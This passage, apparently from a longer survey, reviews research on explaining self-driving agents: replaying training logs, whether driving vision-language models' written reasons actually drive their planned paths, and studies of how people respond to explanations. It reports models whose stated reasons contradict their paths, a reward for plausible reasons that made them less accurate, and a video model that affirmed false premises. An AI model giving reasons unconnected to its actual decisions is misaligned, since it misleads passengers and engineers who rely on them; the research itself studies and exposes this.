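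When the car leaves the road, the agent loses 100 points and the episode ends, so it earns nothing more. Skipping the event removes both effects from training, while neutralising it removes only the penalty. In CliffWalking, one of six small test problems, the agent that skipped its falls fell repeatedly until time ran out. Its estimate for walking toward the cliff stayed at its starting value of 0, compared with −109.17 for the original agent. The neutralised agent still chose to walk away from the edge. In FrozenLake, which served as a control, falling through the ice carries no penalty, and neutralising changed nothing, as expected.

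For each driving stage, Irfan and colleagues tested the three agents from 40 starting positions that had not appeared in training.

| Stage | Bad experiences among all updates | Goals, all kept | Goals, skipped | Goals, neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 2,742 of 14,461 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 20,001 of 78,448 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 11,809 of 60,280 | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 24,227 of 75,980 | 38 | 39 | 38 |
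| Pedestrian | 7,346 of 53,667 | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 75,614 of 344,627 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the pedestrian stage, the agent performed almost as well when trained without its bad experiences, but much worse when trained on them with the penalties removed. This is probably because an update without the penalty still rewards the car for the progress it made, so the agent can learn to favour a dangerous action. From one starting position, the original agent stopped for the pedestrian, while the agent trained with the penalties removed hit them.

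The collapse in the full task is harder to interpret. The two best actions there often had nearly equal values, with a median difference of 0.009, so skipping tens of thousands of updates might ruin the driving whatever they contained. Irfan and colleagues did not test this by skipping an equal number of ordinary updates. The parked-vehicle stage is some evidence against this explanation, since almost a third of its updates came from bad experiences and skipping them made no difference. Each stage was trained only once, so the results might differ in another run.

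### One road departure and one steering decision

The researchers then looked for the experiences behind single decisions. Whenever the original agent reached the goal and an edited one failed, they checked the edited agent's last ten decisions and picked the latest one where the original would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralisation changed the original agent's choice. They searched only the experiences in that situation and in the situations the two actions led to.

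In one case the original agent preferred steering left and braking to going straight with throttle. In training episode 435, it had gone straight with throttle in the same situation and left the road. The replay gives the effect of this event on the difference between the two values:

| Treatment of the event in episode 435 | Value of left and brake minus straight and throttle |
|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 |
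| Neutralised | 0.48 |
| Skipped | −1.49 |

Without the event, the agent would have gone straight. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the total change of 7.63, and the rest of the experience, including the end of the episode, accounts for the other 1.97. Even without its penalty, the event would have been just enough to make the agent brake.

For all 47 distinct decisions of this kind, the search found a group of bad experiences whose removal changed the agent's choice. In 46 of them, the agent switched to the failing agent's action, and in 25, removing a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of bad experiences from unrelated situations changed no choices, but this is a weak control for an agent that uses a table, where distant entries rarely affect each other. A harder test, removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action, changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such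 experiences existed, so the bad experiences were not always the only cause.

Irfan and colleagues also tested whether these decisions mattered for driving. In nine runs, a failing agent drove up to the decision, and the original agent then took over. The original reached the goal in three runs, while a version of the agent with the explaining experiences removed failed in all nine. The two versions differed in only three runs, too few to rule out chance (exact test, p = 0.25). In the six runs where both failed, the car was at most four steps from leaving the road when the original took over.

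Also, the original agent had passed through the situation being explained in only 38 of 140 cases, so the explanations mainly concern what it would have done in situations that another agent had driven into.

The method needs a complete log and the starting table, but no new driving. Irfan and colleagues give no running times, but each group they test requires another replay of the stage's log, which has 344,627 updates for the full task. Each update is simple arithmetic in a table. In a neural network, every update changes weights that many situations share, so an exact replay would amount to training the network again. The researchers therefore expect to need approximations. Even an exact replay shows only the effect of editing a fixed log. If the agent had stayed on the road in episode 435, it would have explored differently afterwards and might have left the road in episode 436.

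### What the agent uses at the junction

When the car reaches the junction, the agent looks up nine values and takes the action with the highest. It does not retrieve episode 435 or forecast a road departure. An engineer can therefore correctly say that the agent prefers to brake because an earlier departure lowered the value of going straight, but not that it brakes because it expects to leave the road.

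A complete log could still show which outcomes that lower value reflects. The update for a belief map uses only logged quantities and the values, so an engineer could replay the training and build the map afterwards. This would require the logs of all the stages, because each stage started from the previous one's table. The agent's coarse features can also give the same description to situations with different rewards, which breaks the assumption that each state and action has a fixed reward. Recording the expected number of each kind of event, such as road departures, would avoid that problem and need much less memory. Irfan and colleagues did not compute such maps, but with them an engineer could tell how much of the lower value comes from expected road departures and how much from slower progress.

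## Explanations in words, compared with what the car does

A value table or a training log is useful mainly to engineers, but many recent driving models produce sentences that anyone can read, such as "the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is waiting". A passenger can check that the car is slowing down by watching the speedometer, but checking that the pedestrian is the reason takes an experiment, because that is a claim about the policy.

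### Reasons supplied by onlookers

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a dataset of human-written reasons for training models to explain driving in words. It contains about 77 hours of human driving in 6,984 dashboard-camera videos. Paid annotators, imagining themselves as driving instructors, wrote down separately what the driver was doing and why, producing over 26,000 pairs of actions and reasons. Because the reasons came from annotators rather than the drivers, Kim and colleagues call even these human reasons rationalisations.

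A neural controller learned from the videos to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. It has an attention layer over 240 image regions. Kim and colleagues then froze the controller and trained a second network to write sentences from the video and the controller's predicted commands. They built three versions of this writer. One receives image features already weighted by the controller's attention. Another computes its own weights $\alpha^e$, but training penalises it for departing from the controller's weights $\alpha^c$:

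$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,\log\frac{\alpha^c_{t,i}}{\alpha^e_{t,i}}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the image regions and $t$ over the frames. If the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on the car ahead and 0.2 elsewhere, and the writer does the reverse, the sum for that frame is 0.83. It is zero if the two maps are identical. The last version has no such penalty. Kim and colleagues call its output a rationalisation, because it justifies the behaviour without using the controller's internal state, and the other two introspective explanations. In one scene the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The introspective explanations gave that slow vehicle as the reason, while the rationalisation was that the car was turning right.

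Alignment makes the network that writes the explanation use the same part of the image as the controller, but the two networks may still use that part differently. If a region contains both a pedestrian and painted stripes, the controller could brake for the stripes while the explanation mentions the pedestrian.

Kim and colleagues scored the sentences with CIDEr-D, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference and gives rarer phrases more weight. They also showed sentences for 250 video intervals to judges, with three judges per interval.

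| Version | CIDEr-D score of the reasons | Reasons judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Controller's own attention | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Penalty for differing attention | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The advantage of alignment is smaller than it looks. The two aligned versions in the table used a controller that had learned to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. With the same controller setting as the rationalising version, they scored only 62.24 and 64.19. The top two results from the judges differ by five intervals out of 250, which could easily be chance.

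Both measures also test plausibility. If the network responded to painted stripes but the annotator wrote about a pedestrian, a faithful explanation would score badly. An explanation can also score well without close study of the scene. When two annotators had described an action in identical words, their reasons scored 200.72 against each other, and a reason borrowed from a different video with the same action still scored 136.72. A network can therefore earn much of the score by learning which reasons usually accompany slowing down. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a successor, BDD-OIA, which consists of complicated scenes annotated with the objects that influenced the decision. This makes the reasons more specific, but they still concern the human driver.

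### Reason first, action first, or both from shared features

Newer systems build on vision-language models, which take in images and text and generate text. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car. Most of these models learn by imitation from recorded paths paired with written reasons, and developers refine some with reinforcement learning.

Whether the words can affect the car's action depends on the order of computation. In Kim and colleagues' system, the action comes first, so the sentence cannot affect it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planner in OmniDrive, a 2025 model, does not receive the generated reasoning. OmniDrive's words and path come from shared features, just as the map and the controls do in the agents with decoded maps.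 Other models write the reason first and then plan with it as part of the input.

Reason-first models look the most trustworthy, but the order only makes influence possible. If $x$ is the input, $c$ the reason and $a$ the path, imitation training minimises

$$-\log p(c,a\mid x) = -\log p(c\mid x) - \log p(a\mid c,x).$$

The second term lets the model use the reason when it predicts the path but doesn't require it to. If $x$ includes the car's speed and recent movements, these may predict the next few seconds so well that the model can ignore $c$. This is related to the copycat problem. The reason and the path will still agree most of the time because both depend on the same scene.

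### A reward for matching words and path

In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA (2025) used training to try to strengthen the link between the model's words and what the car does. The model writes a short reason, then uses it with the images and the car's past motion to generate a path for about the next six seconds. Writing a reason of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan.

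The reasons in the training data were collected more strictly than those in BDD-X. Annotators first marked possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did. They could cite only causes they had already marked, so they couldn't explain a decision by something that happened later. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the 700,000 video segments by a similar procedure. But like the BDD-X annotators, the people and the models were explaining somebody else's driving.

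After training the model by imitation, NVIDIA's researchers refined it with reinforcement learning, using three rewards. For the first, another model grades the stated reason from 0 to 5 against the reference. The second measures whether the text is consistent with the planned path. A program translates the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and gives 1 point if the two match in both speed and direction. It gives 0 if they don't match or if it cannot interpret the text. The third reward scores the path itself, including its safety. The researchers tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

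| Training | Reason grade (0–5) | Words match path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the reason, the reasons improved but matched the car's path less well. This is direct evidence that a developer can make explanations more plausible but less accurate about what the car will do.

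The consistency reward repaired the mismatch, but a model can earn it by changing either the path or the words to fit the other. The check also ignores causes, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" earn the same point if the car slows down. The grade for the reason does cover causes, but it compares them with the reference rather than with whatever produced the path.

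*Alpamayo-R1* also reports that learning to give reasons improves driving. In difficult recorded scenes, the path error was 0.868 metres, against 0.994 for a version trained on paths alone. In 75 closed-loop scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of runs (±2 points) instead of 17 per cent (±3 points). These results do not show that the reason written at a given moment improved the plan made at that moment. As with the segmentation labels of earlier agents, the reasons may have helped the network learn better features during training.

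### Removing the reasons, the images and the car's own motion

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, asked which inputs a driving model needs to plan its path. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples in which GPT-4.1 wrote reasons for the recorded driver's path. They trained versions of one vision-language model with different parts of the data missing. Besides images, the full model receives text describing the car's current state, recent history and navigation goal. The scores below are out of 100 and are for three-second plans. In the closed-loop test, other road users did not react to the car.

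| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning and images, no history | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Reasoning and images, no history or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Reasoning and images only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference, but leaving out the text about the car's motion was very damaging. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. They call this the reasoning-planning disconnect.

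The model without images scored 92.92 even though it could not see a pedestrian to stop for, so the test seldom requires sight. The test is therefore unlikely to detect a benefit from reasoning about what the car sees. NVIDIA's gain from training with reasons was larger in difficult scenes than in ordinary ones, where the error fell only from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether one model's plan depends on its own reasons. The objection holds for the table, but Song and colleagues also changed the full model's reasons while it was running. They replaced its final decision, such as to stop, with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model produce its plan. The scores stayed at 92.39 and 92.17. However, the rest of the reasoning was still in place and could have supported the original plan.

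In their most telling experiment, they mirrored the car's reported sideways movement, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right, without changing the images. The planned manoeuvre also reversed. In every output they inspected, the model's explanation gave a correct reason for going one way, but its planned path went the other way.

A smaller change to the text also had a large effect. The researchers added a false sideways speed equal to 10 per cent of the car's forward speed. At 10 metres per second, a planner that followed this error would end up 3 metres off course after three seconds. Across 300 scenes, the end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice that distance. Relying on a speed reading is sensible when the reading is normally correct, but this planner magnified an error that it could have detected from the images.

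In this study, the model refined with reinforcement learning scored 92.25 and 91.74, slightly below the original. The rewards covered position, speed and answer format, but not agreement between words and plan, so the experiment did not test NVIDIA's remedy.

### Editing the reasons of released models

Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moves when the reason changes, which reveals effects that a driving score can miss. They tested four released models. AutoVLA generates its path and its text in the same sequence. ORION passes an internal vector, not the text, to its planner. The released Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, and Alpamayo-1.5 adds reinforcement learning to the same design.

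For each scene, the researchers let the model write its reason, edited it and had the model plan again. Any change of wording can disturb a network, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta = d(\text{edited reason}) - d(\text{paraphrase}),$$

where $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.7 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.1, the effect of the meaning is 0.6. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. All figures in the table are in metres.

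| Model and dataset | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
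| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Replacing the reason with meaningless dots and line breaks also moved the path more than any of the three changes of decision did. These two models seem to depend much more on having something where the reason usually goes than on what it is.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most clearly to meaning. Each of the three changes of decision moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decision. The two models differ in their later training, so reinforcement learning may have made the plan depend more on the words, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

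A small response can also be desirable. If a pedestrian is visible and the reason is edited to say "the path ahead is clear", a safe planner should rely on the cameras and brake. Ignoring the false text would be evidence against the text as an explanation of the planner's behaviour, but it would also be the safe thing to do. Engineers therefore can't simply aim for the largest response. They could compare the planner's responses to edits that contradict the image with its responses to edits that choose between two safe manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

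The researchers also edited the camera images to erase the object that the model had named as its reason. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasons responded to the edit by no longer mentioning the missing object, but the planned path did not always change. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

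### Reasons that make a model more cautious

A reason can influence a decision without identifying its cause. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They trained two versions of each model, only one of which first wrote a counterfactual in which the cause of the accident was absent.

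The counterfactuals made most of the models more cautious. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correct decisions to stop rose from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent of the cases that called for stopping, but correct decisions to keep speed fell from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent. On videos of normal driving without accidents, the model wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69 per cent of the time with the counterfactuals, compared with 25 per cent without them.

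If the model had learned to recognise causes, hiding the object that caused an accident should change its decision more often than hiding something else. People who took the same test showed this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactuals changed its decision in 52.4 per cent of cases when the researchers hid the cause, 54.6 per cent when they hid an irrelevant object and 51.9 per cent when they hid a patch of background. The version without counterfactuals changed its decision in about 46 per cent of cases whatever they hid. Because hiding irrelevant things changed the decisions about as often, a change after hiding the cause is not evidence that the model had relied on it.

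Adding text to the input also raised false alarms, whether or not the text warned of danger. When Oh and Lee inserted harmless sentences into the input for normal driving, the counterfactual version's false-alarm rate rose from 69 to 79 per cent, compared with 72 per cent after warnings of danger. A developer who saw only that the car brakes more often after reasoning about accidents might conclude that it had become better at spotting them.

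Caution can also improve a benchmark score for the wrong reason, because most recorded paths are nearly straight and a model that seldom turns can still have a low average error. Oh and Lee compared versions of a model with and without counterfactuals on OmniDrive's data. In scenes where the recorded car moved sideways by at least half a metre, the version without counterfactuals planned such a movement 18.9 per cent of the time, and the version with them did so 5.6 per cent of the time.

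### Answers to misleading questions

A car could also use a separate model to answer passengers' questions. Atakishiyev and colleagues tried this with Video-LLaVA, which answers questions about videos, on six driving scenes of 4 to 12 seconds. The model correctly answered ordinary questions about three real recordings. For the other three scenes, which were simulated, they asked questions meant to confuse it.

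In one of these scenes the car turned right, and they asked why it was turning left. The model's answer did not correct the false premise and said that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In another, a leading question produced an answer that described a red traffic light where there was none. In the last, the car drove through a red light, and the model's explanation was that the light had turned green.

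Six hand-picked scenes are not enough to estimate an error rate. All the misleading questions were about simulated scenes, so the unfamiliar images may have contributed to the mistakes. A more informative test would use both kinds of question on the same videos and include newer models.

Video-LLaVA also has no access to the policy that drove the car, so its answers are rationalisations in Kim and colleagues' sense even when they describe the scene correctly. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a log of actions and explanations could help investigators after a crash without witnesses. In the case of the car that ran a red light, a log from this kind of model would have shown the light as green, which is worse for an investigator than no explanation.

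### When words and actions agree

Agreement between a model's words and its actions is easier to measure than the words' influence on those actions, and a model can show much of one and little of the other. Manalu and colleagues took unedited outputs in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM (93 per cent). Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 (46 per cent), about the rate expected by chance. Yet when the researchers swapped or negated the stated decision, AutoVLA's path hardly moved, while Alpamayo-1.5's moved much more.

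The measure may account for part of the poor result for Alpamayo. Alpamayo's reasons often concern small movements around an obstacle, and a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right still ends up to the right. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would remove this problem.

AutoVLA's words are useful to a passenger who only wants to know which way the car will turn, even if they have no effect on the path. A mismatch between the words and the path is also useful to an engineer. The model produces both before the car moves, so a program could compare them and slow the car or raise an alarm when they conflict.

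A match between the explanation and the action reveals much less about the cause. For example, a model might slow down at every painted crossing because of the stripes. At 90 of 100 crossings, a pedestrian is waiting, and the model writes that it is slowing for the pedestrian. At the other ten, it writes that the crossing is clear and that it will keep its speed, but it slows down. The explanation matches the action 90 per cent of the time, although pedestrians never affect the braking.

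A reward for agreement could raise that figure to 100 per cent in several ways. The model might learn to keep its speed at empty crossings, which would make its explanations about pedestrians true. It might instead learn to generate the explanation that it slows down at every crossing, which would also be accurate. Or it might generate a plausible reason unrelated to the stripes, such as that somebody could step out at any moment. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would have to remove the stripes and the pedestrians separately and compare how the path and the explanation change.

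## Studies of people who receive the explanations

Researchers need human participants to find out whether an explanation helps a passenger or a safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car ready to take over. They can check whether the explanation matches the car's path without participants. Many studies with participants measure trust, which can rise even as people get worse at predicting what the car will do.

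Suppose a car stops properly at 80 of 100 crossings. A reassuring explanation might convince a passenger that the car always stops, and her predictions would be right 80 times. A more informative explanation might lead her to correctly predict 18 of the 20 failures and wrongly predict failure at 4 other crossings. She would then be right 94 times, but she would probably trust the car less.

### Concepts inserted into a trained planner

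In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested explanations in a real car. They started with a planner from Motional, a self-driving car company. The planner receives a description of the road and surrounding objects, generates several candidate paths, scores each on how closely it resembles human driving, and selects the one with the highest score. It learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour.

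Their method, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), replaces the planner's final layer, which computes the score. In its place, a concept classifier $C$ produces probabilities for readable concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new layer $R'$ computes the score from those probabilities. If $h$ is the network's summary of the scene and $E(h,\tau_i)$ its encoding of candidate path $\tau_i$, the planner selects

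$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_{\tau_i} R'\big(C(E(h,\tau_i))\big).$$

The classifier learns from scenes labelled by type, and the new scoring layer learns to choose the same paths as the original planner, while the rest of the network stays frozen. Since the score depends only on the classifier's output, the concepts are part of the decision, unlike the forecast pictures of Instance-Aware Predictive Control.

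The display in the car showed the concept probabilities for the selected path as percentages, which do not fully explain the choice. Suppose the scoring layer doubles the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts the probability of "close to another vehicle". A braking path with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 1.1, and a path that keeps going, with 0.2 and 0.1, scores 0.3. The display would show 70 and 30 per cent. An engineer would also need the rejected path's probabilities and the scoring layer's weights to see that the stopped vehicle determined the choice.

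Adding the concepts hardly changed how well the planner drove, with every measure staying within 1 per cent of the original in closed-loop simulation on the nuPlan benchmark. As with the retrained Atari agents, similar scores do not guarantee the same actions. But any difference in actions matters little if the car runs the new planner, as it did in two of the three situations Kenny and colleagues describe.

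The concept names are less reliable. On scenes kept out of training, the classifier found most instances of a concept, with an average recall of 77 per cent. Its precision was only 23 per cent, meaning that more than three-quarters of the concepts it reported were not among the scene's labels. The output called "approaching stopped vehicle" does influence the score, but it may be responding to something else. An explanation can therefore identify the part of the network that caused the braking but give it a misleading name.

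### Three surprises on a closed course

Kenny and colleagues drove the car on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver, an engineer, and a researcher who directed the tests. They did not compare the driver with anyone without the explanations, so this part of the study has no effect size.

In one situation the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car away from them and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car set off. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test, because moving the test car also changed its position relative to everything else. This situation also used a post-hoc variant of CW-Net, in which the concept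 does not determine the path, so the concept could have accompanied the stop without causing it.

Elsewhere, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place, and its speed and the concept's probability followed almost the same curves as before. The distances between the old and new curves were 1.6 and 1.12, compared with an average above 200 for random events.

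Removing the cone refuted the driver's belief. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' account that the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle, because something else at that spot could have raised the same probability. The researchers could have tested part of that account directly by holding the concept's probability near zero for every candidate path and checking whether the car drove on.

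The third situation involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely in every test, but the probability it displayed for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. After noticing this reading, the driver began to switch on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis justified the caution. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based system had overruled the planner each time.

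The driver's original belief that the car would stop for the cyclist was correct in every test. The display corrected the driver's idea of why the car stopped, which would change the driver's predictions only if the backup system failed or reacted too late. For the parked cars and the cone, the display suggested a different forecast from the driver's, and the display's forecast was correct both times. Two cases, both chosen because the car had behaved oddly, are too few to estimate how often a driver with the display would be right.

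### Changing a belief and making a prediction

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants. One group received CW-Net's explanations and a control group received generic ones, so that both had a similar amount to read. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 1.58, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large.

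This is strong evidence that the explanations changed what people believed. But a participant who reads that the car stopped because it was close to another vehicle has a reason to stop blaming the pick-up zone, whether or not the explanation is true. In a fourth situation, which Kenny and colleagues tried but later dropped, the explanation also shifted participants' beliefs, although the concept it named had not caused the car's behaviour.

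The choice of situations also favoured the explanations. The driver began with a wrong belief in all three, so any explanation that made participants doubt the driver improved the result. If the driver had been right in half the situations, the researchers could have measured how often an explanation led people to abandon a correct belief. With a precision of 23 per cent, that could happen often.

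The study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The university's account of it, MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do in online studies based on situations recorded on the roads of Las Vegas. The article does not give the size of the improvement or explain how the researchers measured it. It gives the size of the classifier's training data, 130 million labelled scenes, but not the classifier's accuracy.

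Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, adds that the team collected data on public roads as well as the private track. He is a senior author of the study and works for Motional, so his account is not independent. He describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps" that CW-Net could help explain. A planner with fewer gaps would surprise its driver less often and leave fewer mistaken beliefs to correct.

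### Ratings of causal explanations

Other researchers have asked people to judge the explanations themselves. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed CEMA, a program that answers passengers' questions about a car's decisions. They tested it on IGP2, a planner that searches through simulated futures and is not a learned end-to-end policy. CEMA needs only a model that can simulate the traffic forward, and that model can include a trained policy.

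To explain a lane change, CEMA returns to a moment before it, simulates 100 ways the traffic could have continued, and separates those in which the car changes lanes from those in which it does not. It finds the purpose by comparing the average of each kind of reward $r_j$ in the two groups:

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid \text{lane change}] - \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid \text{no lane change}].$$

If the car reaches its destination in 12 seconds on average with the lane change and 17 without it, CEMA can explain that changing lanes saves time. To find causes in the surrounding traffic, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles do. In one scenario, CEMA explained that the vehicle ahead would be slower because that vehicle was going to brake and turn right.

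These causes are correlations across simulated futures. If the vehicle ahead always brakes before turning, CEMA cannot reliably distinguish whether the planner responds to the braking or the turn. Its answers did agree with explanations that the planner's developers had written for four scenarios, and remained stable when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the traffic in one scenario to 20 vehicles. Two of those developers, Gyevnar and Albrecht, also co-wrote the CEMA paper.

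In the study, 54 people watched animated videos of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then used a five-point scale to rate ten explanations for each scenario, drawn at random from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 best human ones. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.31, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower. Gyevnar and colleagues treat this difference as not significant and report a p-value of 0.21, but the estimate is twice its standard error, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.05. When they did not mark CEMA's explanations in bold, the gap was 0.22 and clearly significant.

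The people who wrote the human explanations had seen only the animation and knew nothing about the planner's calculations. Their explanations are rationalisations, like those of the annotators who described dashboard videos, yet they scored nearly as well as CEMA's. A good rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. For CEMA, the comparisons with the developers' explanations are better evidence.

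Gyevnar and colleagues also measured trust. Half the participants answered trust questions before rating the explanations and half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, with a standard error of 0.05. That difference can't be credited to CEMA alone, because the second group had read mostly human explanations. On average, fewer than two of the ten explanations for each scenario came from CEMA. The study also can't show whether the extra trust was justified, because participants didn't have to predict what the car would do next.

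Trust remained low even after the explanations. Several participants commented that they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, so they may have understood its reasons and disagreed with them. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite *Tactical-Level Explanation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which explaining a car's behaviour only in terms of manoeuvres such as lane changes had little effect on drivers' trust. Such an explanation could still have helped drivers anticipate the next lane change.

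### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) studied the effects of mistakes in explanations. Their 232 participants experienced simulated drives in which the car behaved identically but its explanations were accurate or had a low or high level of error. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) covers the same experiment and gives the averages.

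| Level of error | Comfort in relying on the car | Preference for relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.59 | 3.65 |
| Low | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| High | 2.71 | 1.60 |

The preference for relying on the car was a yes-or-no choice that the researchers rescaled to run from 1 to 10. If 1 stands for "no" and 10 for "yes", participants chose to rely on the car about 29 per cent of the time with accurate explanations, 16 per cent with a low level of error and 7 per cent with a high level. Errors had a worse effect in situations where more harm could follow. People who already trusted self-driving cars, or knew more about them, gave higher ratings overall.

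Participants also rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving had not changed. Whether this was a mistake depends on how a car produces its explanations. If the explanation comes from the planner's own calculations, an error in it may be a sign that the planner has interpreted the road incorrectly, and a passenger is right to worry. An error is no evidence about the driving if a separate model generates the explanation from the video. A fluent and accurate explanation from a separate model could also make a poor policy seem competent.

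These findings conflict with the experience on the test track. The message "Approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribed the road beside the traffic cone, and a passenger would have heard it as an error, but it alerted the driver that something other than the cone might be stopping the car. A company that selected explanations for passengers' comfort would tend to remove such messages, much as NVIDIA's reward for well-written reasons made those reasons match the car's path less often.

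People also expect a car to detect what happens around it. Atakishiyev and colleagues report a survey of 296 people on the "Molly problem", in which a car with nobody inside hits a girl and no one else sees it. Of those surveyed, 97 per cent expected the car's software to detect the collision, and 94 per cent thought the car should have stopped.

The case of the cyclist on the test track shows that different parts of one car can hold conflicting records. Investigators with only the perception log would have concluded that the car had registered the cyclist, while the planner's concept readings would have suggested that it had not.

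### Asking people what the car will do

To measure how well participants predict the car's actions, researchers could pause a recording just before the car acts, ask participants what it will do, and compare their answers with what it did. The recordings would have to include ordinary scenes as well as failures, because otherwise participants could do well by always expecting the car to fail.

The control group matters too. Kenny and colleagues' generic text controls for the effort of reading but not for the persuasive effect of a specific reason. A third group could receive explanations taken from other scenes, much as Manalu and colleagues gave a driving model decisions from other scenes. If these explanations improved predictions as much as the real ones, the improvement would not be due to their content.

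Participants should also state how confident they are in their predictions. Suppose they predict correctly 60 per cent of the time with or without an explanation, but their average confidence rises from 60 to 80 per cent when they have one. They would probably report more trust and satisfaction, and they would be slower to take over when the car was about to make a mistake. The ratings in the CEMA study could not detect this overconfidence.

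Animated and simulated drives leave out some of the demands of a real drive. Online participants can give the explanation their full attention and lose nothing by misjudging the car, whereas a safety driver has to watch the road, read the display and decide within a second or two whether to brake. The track trial included these demands, but with a trained professional who knew that the tests concerned the explanations. A passenger reading her messages when the car brakes may not look at the display at all.

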